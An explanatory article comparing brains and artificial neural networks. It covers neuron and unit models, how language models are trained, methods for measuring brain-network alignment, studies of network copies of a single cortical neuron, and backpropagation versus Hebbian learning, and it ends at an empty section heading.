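# Brains and artificial neural networks: what comparing them can show about learned bias and belief

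## What is being compared, and what a match can show

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements with adjustable connections between them. Its inventors took the idea, and much of the vocabulary, from the brain. Such networks now recognise objects in photographs, and the language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT are also neural networks. Over roughly the past decade, neuroscientists have compared the activity inside these networks with recordings from living brains, while psychologists have given language models tests originally designed for people. Both groups report similarities, some in how brains and networks represent an image or a sentence, others in errors of reasoning or attitudes to social groups.

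Such a resemblance is harder to interpret. Two systems may give the same answers for unrelated reasons. They may also hold information in a similar form but use it differently, or they may work in the same way. We can learn about people from a finding about a network in only some of these cases.

### Neurons, synapses and units

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. It receives signals mostly on branching fibres called dendrites. If the combined effect of these signals passes a certain level, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a longer fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects the next. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more likely to send a spike of its own (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). The size of that effect is called the strength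 of the synapse, and it can change with experience.

The corresponding element of an artificial network is a unit. It takes in numbers x1 to xn, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

y = f(w1x1 + ... + wnxn + b)

A common choice of f leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and b = −0.1. For inputs of 1.0 and 0.5, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2.0, the total drops to 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.1 and the output is 0. The positive weight acts like an excitatory synapse and the negative weight like an inhibitory one, though real neurons do much more than compute this sum. A network feeds the outputs of one layer of units into the next, and training changes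 the weights and constants while f stays fixed.

The borrowing dates from 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the neuron. *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind* describes the model's neuron as either on or off (1 or 0), depending on a logical calculation on the 1s and 0s that reach it. With two inputs and a threshold of two, the neuron fires only if both inputs are on, which is logical "and"; with a threshold of one, it computes "or". Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, presented his perceptron in 1958. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes him as framing it "in terms of probability theory rather than symbolic logic". An element of the perceptron becomes active when the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches a threshold θ. Moving θ to the other side of the inequality gives the modern formula,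 with b = −θ. The perceptron added learning, since its connections changed with experience. Networks with many layers became practical later, with backpropagation, a procedure for working out how each weight should change.

Both fields thus inherited the principle that a system stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. They have otherwise drifted apart, according to *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. Its main example is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Transformers lack the looping connections that are common in the brain and do not internally track the passage of time. They also multiply one set of activities by another, which neurons could do only awkwardly. Any likeness between a language model and a brain therefore has to arise despite these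 differences.

### How a language model is trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is" it might at first give "Paris" a probability of 0.001. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that followed and changes all the weights slightly, so that "Paris" would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this over a huge amount of human writing. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, since a plausible continuation of one question may be another question. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with suitable replies, and they usually add a stage that rewards the replies that people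 (or other models) prefer. A human-like error or attitude in a chat assistant could therefore come from at least two sources, the writing it learned from and the later choices of the people who trained it to be helpful.

### Four meanings of "bias", and one of "belief"

In the formula for a unit, the bias is the constant b. It sets how much input the unit needs before it responds and is unrelated to prejudice.

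Inductive bias is a property of a whole learner. It is whatever leads the learner to settle on one rule when many fit its examples, as they do for any finite set. After 2, 4, 8, the next number might be 16 if the rule is doubling, or 14 if the steps grow by two each time. Without an inductive bias, a learner could not go beyond its examples at all. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and units, brings inductive biases with it and so influences what the network can learn. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which favours rules that hold wherever an object appears.

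Psychologists use the remaining two senses. An associative bias is a learned tendency to link a group with an attribute, such as women with the home, and a person can have it while sincerely rejecting the idea. A cognitive bias is a systematic, rather than random, departure from a stated norm of logic, probability or choice. Someone who rates "a bank clerk who is also an activist" as more probable than "a bank clerk" breaks a rule of probability, because everyone who fits the first description also fits the second. Calling a judgment a cognitive bias is justified only to the extent that the norm is. An associative bias may involve no mistake in reasoning, because the link may accurately reflect a pattern in what the person has read or the network was trained on.

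As a working definition, a "belief" is a state that aims at truth and guides action. It aims at truth in that it should change with the evidence and is mistaken if false, whereas a wish or a daydream is not mistaken merely because the world differs from it. It guides action in that it combines with the holder's goals to shape what the holder does. A woman who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, tells others that it is raining, and changes her mind when she looks out of the window and sees that it is dry. The definition excludes things that are easily confused with belief when using a questionnaire. An actor who speaks a line need not believe it, and the sentence "it is raining" on a sheet of paper can be true or false but does not guide action. Whether any state inside a language model meets the definition is still disputed.

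### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

The claim that two systems are alike can mean three things, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that they behave alike, giving the same responses to the same inputs and ideally making the same errors. A stronger claim is that they share a representation, meaning that patterns of activity in both carry the same information in a similar arrangement and that the rest of each system uses it. The strongest is that they share a mechanism, meaning that both turn input into output through the same sequence of causal steps.

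These claims line up roughly with the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), the computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical form. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives examples of implementation: Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, or a person sorting index cards by hand.

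Sorting also shows why two systems can match at one level and differ at another. One clerk sorts 1,000 cards by taking each in turn and comparing it with the cards already sorted until she finds its place, which takes about 250,000 comparisons on average. Another splits the pile in half, sorts each half in this same way, and merges the two, which takes fewer than 10,000. The finished piles are identical, so an observer who sees only the piles can tell that both clerks sort, but not how. An observer who also times them on piles of different sizes learns much more, because the first clerk's time grows faster as the pile gets larger.

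Sameness of behaviour belongs mostly to the computational level, but it fits there only loosely, because two systems can agree on every item of a test while solving different problems. For example, one child may add the numbers while another has memorised the answer sheet. The algorithmic level covers both representations and the processes that act on them. Claims of shared mechanism are about those processes, and the most ambitious claims extend towards the implementation level. The question is always how the steps are organised, since nobody supposes that a silicon chip and a piece of cortex are physically alike.

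Even the weakest claim takes some work to establish, because a model's outputs are often not the kind of thing that psychologists measure in people, as Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. Researchers have to supply a linking hypothesis, a rule that connects the two. One common rule uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and the hypothesis is that people read the second word more slowly. Another rule is to give the model the same instructions as the human participants and score its answers, though small changes in the wording can alter the result. Shah and colleagues warn that a good fit under one linking hypothesis may vanish under another. A reported match therefore depends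 on both the model and the linking hypothesis.

### Measuring a match with the brain

Researchers usually compare representations by showing the same pictures or sentences to a person and a network and comparing the activity in each. Many of the human recordings come from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. A network has no voxels, so researchers need a way to relate its activity to the voxel measurements.

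An encoding model is one such bridge. It is a regression, usually linear, that predicts brain activity from the network's activity. Suppose that a network has two units and that a single voxel gives these responses to three pictures:

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Voxel response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The rule "twice A plus B" fits all three. Researchers then test the rule on a picture they did not use to fit it. If the new picture drives unit A to 2 and unit B to 1, the rule predicts 5, and a recorded response of 4.6 would be close. The alignment score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses over many such pictures.

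In practice a network has thousands of units, and researchers fit each voxel or neuron separately. Doerig and colleagues point out that this method allows a single unit to account for thousands of brain cells with broadly similar preferences, or an early layer of the network to predict a late stage of processing in the brain. This freedom can hide real differences between rival networks.

A raw score is also hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the recordings are, because a voxel responds a little differently each time a person sees the same picture. If 64% of the variation in a voxel's responses comes from the pictures and the rest is noise, two runs of the same experiment will correlate at about 0.64. A model that predicts the picture-driven part exactly would correlate with a single run at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64, so 0.8 is the noise ceiling. A network that scores 0.6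 has reached 75% of that ceiling. Researchers who report explained variance square both numbers (0.36 against 0.64) and get 56% for the same network and data. Both percentages describe how well the network predicts this recording for these stimuli, not how much of the brain's workings it has captured.

Representational similarity analysis avoids the fitting step. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe measuring the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes and recording how far apart each pair of patterns is. The table of distances shows which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* introduces the method by comparing the urban layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which differ vastly in size but might still have a similar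 arrangement.

In a brain region, the distance between the patterns for a dog and a cat might be 0.2, for a cat and a car 0.8, and for a dog and a car 0.9. In a layer of a network, where distances are on an unrelated scale, the same pairs might be 1, 5 and 6 apart. The order is the same, so the rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, the highest possible. With only three pairs this means little, because a random ordering would match one time in six. Real studies use more stimuli. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* compared 24 objects, which gives 276 pairs, across brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp and the layers of a network.

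The toy example has another weakness that more pairs would not fix. Dogs and cats have roughly the same shape, but they also both have fur, so a system that registers only shape and one that registers only texture could produce the same table of distances from these pictures. Telling the systems apart requires pictures that separate shape from texture, such as a furry car.

### Why a match may prove little

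Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how researchers argue from such results. On their reading, much of the literature assumes that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do. Researchers then infer from an observed correlation that the model does what humans do. This inference is valid, but Guest and Martin hold that the assumption is false and that nobody would defend it if asked directly. Researchers can defend the converse, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But using the converse and an observed correlation to conclude that the model works as people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, the same mistake as reasoning that it must have rained because the street is wet.

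The inference fails because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and keep the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. You cannot learn about the inside of one by opening the other, and it would be absurd to conclude that the digital clock needs winding because the clockwork one does.

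They also notice that the field treats evidence for and against the likeness differently. Engineers can alter the pixels in a photograph of a panda in ways that people cannot see, and a network will then label it a gibbon. Anyone who took the original conditional seriously should count such failures against the likeness as confidently as they count successes for it. Researchers tend instead to conclude that the network needs different training or an extra component.

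One objection is that scientists offer correlations as evidence, not logical proof. Guest and Martin accept that inference to the best explanation has the same form as the fallacy and is legitimate, provided there are good explanations to choose from, but they doubt the field has them yet. If a match is treated as evidence, though, we can ask how strong that evidence is, and a short calculation shows what its strength depends on.

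Imagine 100 candidate networks, of which 20 share the brain's mechanism for some task. The prior probability that any one of them does is 20%. Suppose that a network with the shared mechanism passes the test for a match with a probability of 0.9, and a network without it passes with a probability of 0.6. Then 18 of the 20 pass, but so do 48 of the other 80. Of the 66 networks that match, 18 share the mechanism, which is 27%. The match has moved the probability by only seven points. Now let the networks without the shared mechanism pass with a probability of only 0.1. Eight of them match, and the share becomes 18 out of 26, or 69%. In general,

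P(shared | match) = P(match | shared) × P(shared) / P(match)

where P(match) counts matches from both kinds of network. The numbers here are invented and nobody has measured the real ones. But the score itself was equally good in both cases. What changed was how easily a network that works differently could have achieved it.

Much of the disagreement is about that quantity. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told The Transmitter that she found the similarity between image networks and the visual brain astonishing because it did not have to be there. In the terms of the calculation, she expected a low figure for networks without a shared mechanism. Other results raise that figure. Doerig and colleagues note that even networks with random weights explain some of the variance in neural recordings, and they conclude that a single network's score tells us little. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks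 All Predict* recommends comparing untrained architectures to find out how much of a match the architecture provides before any learning.

The same invented numbers help illustrate the asymmetry that troubles Guest and Martin. On the lenient test, 2 of the 20 networks with the shared mechanism fail, as do 32 of the other 80, so a failure lowers the probability of a shared mechanism from 20% to about 6%. Failing an easy test is more informative than passing it, but researchers usually give more weight to passing.

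### The case for networks as models

Doerig and colleagues answer the complaint about failures with an argument from the philosophy of science. A theory yields predictions only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, in this case about the training images, the learning rule and the quality of the recordings. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. When planets departed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. The response to the panda can be reasonable in the same way.

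It can also be an excuse, so researchers need a criterion for telling the two apart. Doerig and colleagues take theirs from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a core of assumptions that its members hold fixed and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they test and revise. It is progressive as long as the revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when they only explain away failures. The core assumptions of the programme they call neuroconnectionism are that brain science needs complex models with distributed processing and that artificial networks are a suitable language for such models. They place networks in a "Goldilocks zone" because networks are simple enough to train on real tasks, yet close enough to biology for researchers to relate their parts to neurons and brain regions.

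An experimenter can therefore test a hypothesis by comparing two networks instead of looking for a high score. She builds them to differ in one of four ingredients: architecture, training data, objective or learning rule. She then checks which fits the brain better. When researchers compared networks with and without looping connections, keeping the data, objective and learning rule the same, the looping networks matched human neural dynamics and reaction times better. Because both kinds of network were tested on the same data with the same procedure, permissive fitting alone is a less likely explanation for the difference. Shah and colleagues ask for the same kind of contrast in psychology, writing that a match in a single model is at most a "proof of possibility".

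Some tests go beyond correlation. Doerig and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fitted a network to neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, then used it to design images that should drive chosen neurons harder. These images drove the neurons more strongly than any natural image the researchers had tried. A model that fitted only an accident of one data set could not easily produce this result. The result shows that the network has captured what these neurons respond to, but the brain could still arrive at the response through different steps.

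The researchers who call the programme "progressive" are among its members, and how far it has earned the label is a matter of judgement. For some years, networks that did better on engineering benchmarks also predicted brain activity better, but these researchers concede that by 2023 newer architectures performed their tasks better and matched neural data worse. Borrowing the best engineering model was no longer an easy way to get a good model of the brain.

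Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, use networks to study why the brain has the properties it has. This approach depends less on shared mechanisms. They train a network for a task that people perform and see whether a human peculiarity appears without being built in. If it does, and if it doesn't appear in networks trained for other tasks, the peculiarity is probably a consequence of getting good at that task.

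People, for example, are unusually bad at recognising faces upside down. *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* reports the same weakness in networks trained to recognise faces. Networks trained to recognise objects did not show it, even when they had also learned to detect faces and had seen as many faces as the face-recognition networks. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars, and one trained on inverted faces did worse with upright ones. The natural explanation is that the effect comes from training to make fine distinctions among things that nearly always appear the same way up, and that faces are special to us because we have had that training.

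The example of the two clocks does not undermine this argument, which is made at Marr's computational level. The argument would hold even if the network and the brain solved the problem by different steps, much as birds and aircraft both have wings because both have to meet the demands of flight. Its weak point is the choice of contrast, because the explanation holds only if networks without the relevant training fail to show the effect. Some later simulations found an inversion effect in networks that had learned only objects before researchers adapted them to identify faces.

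## A cortical neuron and an artificial unit

Cortical neurons do more than compute the weighted sum in the formula for a unit. To estimate how much more, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked in a 2021 study in *Neuron* how large an artificial network has to be to stand in for a single cell. Beniaguev's *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reprints the study and argues more broadly that neuroscientists have underrated single neurons.

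### Copying a cell with a network

The researchers chose a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex. Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex and are named for the shape of their cell bodies. Short basal dendrites spread out around the cell body, while a longer apical dendrite extends towards the surface of the brain and ends in fine branches called the tuft. No experimenter can control thousands of synapses on a living cell at once, so the researchers used a detailed computer simulation of a cell from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. The simulation divides the cell into 639 compartments and calculates the voltage in each from equations for the currents through ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms cross the cell's membrane.

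The researchers sent random spikes to excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over the dendrites, at rates that rose and fell. At its peak, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. Over more than 200 hours of simulated time, the cell fired about once a second on average.

They then trained artificial networks to copy the cell. For every millisecond, a network received the recent input spikes and predicted the voltage at the cell body and the probability that the cell would fire. The successful networks were temporal convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every moment. The first one to meet the researchers' standard had seven layers with 128 filters each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input.

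The researchers scored the spike predictions using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The seven-layer network scored 0.9911, and it explained 94.6% of the variance in the voltage.

An AUC of 0.99 still allows many false spikes, because there were about 999 silent milliseconds for every spike. To turn the network's probabilities into definite spikes, the researchers chose a cut-off that gave false spikes in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two a second for a cell that fires once a second. Some of these errors matter little, since a spike predicted one millisecond early counts as both a false spike and a miss. The network also matched the cell closely on inputs unlike those in its training, such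 as inputs that arrived in synchronised waves or on only a few branches.

To find out how many layers were needed, the researchers trained 137 networks of different sizes and set a pass mark of 0.9910. For the full cell, the networks that passed had five to eight layers. The researchers also tried the method on the integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. A network with one hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) was enough for this model, so the method can find a small network when one is sufficient.

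| Simulated cell | Copying network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.9973 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Full layer 5 cell | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9769 |
| Full layer 5 cell | 7 layers of 128 filters | 0.9911 |

### NMDA receptors and dendritic branches

Much of the difference between the full cell and the simpler ones comes from the NMDA receptor. At most excitatory synapses in the cortex, the sending neuron releases glutamate, which acts on two main types of receptor, AMPA and NMDA. AMPA receptors let current in whenever glutamate binds to them. NMDA receptors do so only if the voltage in that part of the dendrite is already raised, because at rest a magnesium ion blocks the channel. A synapse with NMDA receptors therefore has a larger effect if its neighbours have just been active. NMDA currents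 also last longer. In the simulation, they faded with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 for AMPA.

An invented example shows why this makes the cell harder to copy. Suppose that input A alone raises the voltage by 1 millivolt, input B alone also raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 5. A weighted sum that is right for each input alone must give 2 for the pair. Adding one hidden unit corrects the error. Let A and B be 1 when active and 0 when silent, and let f turn negative totals into zero and leave other totals unchanged. Then f(A + B − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are active, and the formula A + B + 3f(A + B − 1) gives 1 for A alone, 1 for B alone and 5 for both. A real dendrite has thousands of synapses whose effects depend on one another's position and timing, so a network needs many such hidden units, including some that correct the output of others.

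If enough NMDA receptors open on one stretch of dendrite, their current raises the voltage, which unblocks more of them and produces an NMDA spike. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of research on active dendrites, describes the spike as spreading only about 30 micrometres along a branch and lasting 50 to 100 milliseconds. It works roughly like a logical "and", since it requires several inputs close together in space and time. Dendrites also produce brief, local sodium spikes and much larger calcium spikes. Several NMDA spikes can help set off a calcium spike in the apical dendrite, and the calcium spike can make the whole neuron fire a rapid burst.

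Beniaguev and his co-authors tested the role of the receptors by removing them from the simulation and raising the input rates until the cell fired as often as before. A network with a single hidden layer and 43 milliseconds of input could then copy the cell accurately enough. Without the receptors, each synapse's effect was shorter and depended less on neighbouring synapses. Inputs to the tuft, which had mattered in the full cell, had almost no influence on the predicted spikes. Copying the cell still took far more than the one hidden unit that was enough for the integrate-and-fire neuron, so other channels and the shape of the dendrites must contribute. Confining the synapses to a smaller part of the dendrites made the cell easier to copy, which fits the idea that the complexity comes from the receptors and the branching together.

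They also examined a branch with nine synapses on a different pyramidal cell and found that a network with four hidden units could copy it. One of these units responded most strongly when inputs arrived in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The researchers then activated the nine synapses in many different orders. Although they had trained the network only on random inputs, its predictions of the peak voltage correlated with the simulated values at 0.99, compared with 0.86 for a formula from earlier work. So a single branch can distinguish "A then B" from "B then A", which a unit that only adds up simultaneous inputs cannot do.

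### What the number of layers measures

Beniaguev and his co-authors describe five to eight layers as an upper bound on the depth of network needed to match a cortical neuron, because their training might have missed a smaller network that does equally well. The figure also depends on how close the match must be. A network with a single hidden layer scored 0.977 on the full cell, which was too low for the researchers' purposes but still a partial success.

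A later result suggests that the bound is loose. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) reproduced the same simulated cell's behaviour to the same standard with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. Their model needed only 10 to 20 memory values, which fade at different rates. Each millisecond, it combines new inputs with these memories in a small network with one hidden layer and carries the result to the next millisecond. It can therefore do over successive moments the work that a convolutional network does in successive layers.

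Spieler and colleagues also built some of the cell's structure into their small model. They grouped neighbouring inputs into branches before combining them, and the model did worse if this grouping did not match the cell. A standard recurrent network without the grouping needed 266,000 adjustable numbers. All three models copied the same cell, so the depth and size of a copying network depend on more than the cell. The comparison with and without NMDA receptors is more reliable because the researchers used the same method on both versions of the cell.

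Another limit is that these networks copied a simulation, so they could not reproduce anything about living neurons that the simulation leaves out. They also had to reproduce all of the cell's responses, whether or not the animal uses them. A network that predicted how a flag flaps in a gusty wind might also need many layers, though a flag doesn't compute anything. The experiments show that the cell's response to its inputs is complicated enough to support elaborate computations, but not which computations it performs in a living brain.

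### Other differences between cells and units

Besides dendrites, the formula for a unit leaves out the timing of spikes. A unit's output is a number, which neuroscientists often interpret as a firing rate, the average number of spikes over some period. A neuron sends separate spikes, and their timing can matter. One layer 5 pyramidal cell typically contacts another at three to eight places, whereas an artificial network has a single weight for each connection. Contacts near the cell body produce a brief change in voltage there, and distant ones produce a slower change, so one incoming spike has several effects with different time courses. Beniaguev and his colleagues added multiple contacts of this kind to an integrate-and-fire neuron and found that it could learn about three times as many precisely timed output spikes.

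An artificial unit can also excite one target and inhibit another, through positive and negative weights, and training can reverse either sign. A cortical neuron generally excites all its targets or inhibits them all, so inhibition requires separate cells. Some types of inhibitory cell contact the far dendrites of pyramidal cells, and others contact the near ones. In principle, an excitatory and an inhibitory cell that receive the same inputs can together do what one unit with mixed signs does. But a unit that only adds up its inputs has no equivalent to the placement of inhibition on particular parts of a dendrite.

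Most artificial networks use only a few kinds of unit. Beniaguev estimates that a given species' brain has several hundred types of neuron, though any count depends on how finely biologists divide them. The types differ in shape, in their ion channels and possibly in how their synapses change with experience. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) presents this diversity as a possible source of ideas for better AI.

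Neurons also respond to chemicals that spread through the tissue and affect many cells at once. Hu and colleagues link one of these, dopamine, to reward and error, and another, acetylcholine, to attention and novelty. Cortical circuits also contain many loops. Excitatory cells in the upper layers of the cortex connect densely to one another. Pyramidal cells receive feedback from other regions mainly on their apical dendrites, and signals from the senses mainly on their basal ones. If both arrive together, the cell can fire a burst, so a single neuron can detect that sensory input fits its context. Some artificial networks have loops too, though transformers do not.

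### Can a group of units replace a neuron?

None of these differences shows that whole networks and whole brains must represent the world differently. A single unit may be a poor model of a neuron, but several units together can be a good one. The simplest example is "exclusive or", a rule that requires a response when exactly one of two inputs is active. A single unit with a threshold cannot compute it. The threshold must be zero or more for the unit to stay silent without input, and both weights must be above the threshold for it to respond to either input alone. The sum of the weights is then also above the threshold, so the unit wrongly responds when both inputs are active. Two hidden units are enough, since f(A + B) − 2f(A + B − 1) gives 0 for no input, 1 for either input alone and 0 for both. According to Hu and colleagues, a single branch of a human pyramidal neuron can compute this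 rule using a calcium spike.

If a small network can copy each neuron, a large network made of these copies should respond much as the original circuit does. Encoding models and representational similarity analysis do not require each unit to correspond to one neuron, so a match found with either method could be genuine even if no unit resembled any cell.

Liu, Mavor-Parker and Barry (2022), in *Functional Connectome*, trained standard networks to reproduce the outputs of toy circuits with several features of the brain, including elements with different response functions, missing connections and, in some versions, feedback. As a share of the error from always predicting the average, the best network's error was about 15% for a purely feedforward circuit, about 26% for a circuit with feedback and about 29% for the most complex circuit. The standard networks captured most of what these circuits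 did, though feedback made the task harder. Because the circuits were made of simple elements without dendrites, the experiment supports leaving some of the brain's variety and wiring out of a model, but it doesn't test whether a model can also leave out what happens inside a cell.

Engineers' success with simple units is another reason to think the detail can be left out. Hu and colleagues, who want AI to borrow more from dendrites, acknowledge that networks of simple units still do best on large tests of vision and language. The dendrite-inspired systems in their review are competitive on narrower tasks, and one matched a standard image network at classifying motion with 90% less training data. The success of simple units is good evidence that active dendrites are not necessary for recognising objects or producing fluent text, but it is weaker evidence about the brain, which may achieve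 similar abilities in a different way and has to run on about 20 watts.

Beniaguev takes the opposite view. He writes that as long as neuroscientists picture a neuron as a sum and a threshold, their attempts to understand brain circuits are "in many ways doomed to fail". But he also proposes a simplification, which is to describe how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, and how experience changes this, so that researchers can ignore the underlying chemistry. Specialists in dendrites disagree about how finely to divide a neuron, with proposals ranging from whole dendritic regions to single spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit. Both camps therefore accept that a model has to leave something out, but they disagree about how much it can leave out before it gives wrong answers about the circuit.

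Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from the memory-based model neuron described above and varied its complexity. They held the total number of adjustable values fixed, so networks with more complex neurons had fewer of them. The tasks were to add two spoken digits and to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. Neurons of intermediate complexity did best on both. When the researchers quadrupled the total number of adjustable values on the text task, the best design had both more neurons and more complex ones, going from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. The result suggests that very simple units can be an inefficient use of adjustable values, which might help to explain why evolution produced complicated neurons. It does not show that a large enough network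 of simple units would fail.

Replacing neurons with groups of units is hardest to justify when it comes to learning. In a network that copies a cell, the hidden weights represent the cell's physical properties. Beniaguev and his co-authors point out that experience mainly changes the synapses, which correspond to the copy's first layer, although individual branches can also change. Ordinary training changes the weights in every layer. A brain circuit and an artificial network might therefore be able to compute the same functions but have different inductive biases, and so learn different functions from the same examples. An experimenter could look for this difference by training networks of simple and complex neurons on the same pictures and comparing both with the same brain recordings. Spieler and colleagues compared such networks on task performance, which leaves open whether their internal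 representations differ.

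## How synapses and weights are changed by learning

Training stores associations in a language model by changing its weights. Most neuroscientists think experience stores associations in people by changing synapses. If weights and synapses change by similar rules, a bias in a network might show how people learn the same bias. If the rules differ, networks and people could still learn the same bias from the same patterns, but the network would be a poorer guide to how people learn it.

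Brains and artificial networks both have to work out which connections caused an error and how each should change, a problem called credit assignment. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

### Backpropagation on two weights

A chain of two weights is enough to show how the procedure works. An input x passes through a weight w1 to a hidden unit h, and h passes through a weight w2 to the output y. To keep the arithmetic simple, the units only pass on what they receive, so h = w1x and y = w2h. Let x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2. Then h is 0.5 and y is 1. If the target t is 2, the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is half the squared error:

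L = ½(y − t)² = ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5

The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases:

gradient for w2 = (y − t) × h = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

gradient for w1 = (y − t) × w2 × x = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the loss. The gradient for w1 is larger in magnitude partly because w2 doubles any change in h on its way to the output. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, w1 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and w2 from 2 to 2.05. The output becomes 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and the loss falls to about 0.16.

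In a deeper network, the training program starts at the output and works backwards. To get the errors in each earlier layer, it multiplies the errors in the layer after it by the weights connecting the two, and by the slope of each unit's function. A single backward pass therefore gives the gradient for every weight. Al Mubasher and Awad survey many neural network designs in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) and find that the designs have diversified much more than the training methods. The largest networks still rely on this method, backpropagation, or close relatives of it.

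### Why a synapse cannot do the same

The gradient for w2 depends on the error at the output and on h, the quantities at the two ends of that connection. The gradient for w1 also depends on w2, the weight of a later connection. A computer program can look up w2 in memory, but a synapse in the position of w1 has no access to it. Signals cross most synapses in only one direction, so information about the error would have to return by a separate route. To give the correct gradient, that route would need a strength equal to w2 and would have to change whenever learning changed w2, a requirement known as the weight transport problem.

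Timing is another obstacle. Backpropagation works in two phases, and *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) points out that the network must store its activity from the forward phase for use in the backward phase. Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* that neurons, by contrast, send and receive signals in both directions all the time.

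In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a rule that avoids both problems. A synapse becomes stronger when the neurons on either side of it are active together:

change in w = η × (activity before the synapse) × (activity after it)

Here η is the step size. If η is 0.1, both weights in the chain rise by 0.05, and the output rises from 1 to about 1.13. This reduces the error only by luck, because the Hebbian rule does not include the target. If the target had been 0, the weights would have changed by the same amounts and the error would have increased.

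Galloni and colleagues applied a Hebbian rule to a multilayer network for recognising handwritten digits. They kept the total strength of each unit's inputs constant so that the weights could not grow without limit. Hidden units became selective for particular digits, but their preferred images varied little and resembled the average image of a digit. Some units responded to more than one digit, and the network classified images poorly.

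Many biological models add a third factor to Hebb's rule, such as a chemical that signals reward or novelty. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) points out that these chemicals act slowly and reach many cells at once. In the chain, a general signal that the output was too low would be enough, since both weights should rise. In a larger network, some weights should rise while others fall, and a signal common to all of them cannot specify which.

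Hebbian learning is well suited to simple associations. If a child often hears two words together, the neurons that respond to those words are often active together, and the connections between those neurons become stronger. Backpropagation would also link the words in a language model, because the link helps the model predict one word from the other. An association shared by a person and a model is therefore weak evidence that they share a learning rule.

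### Biological substitutes for backpropagation

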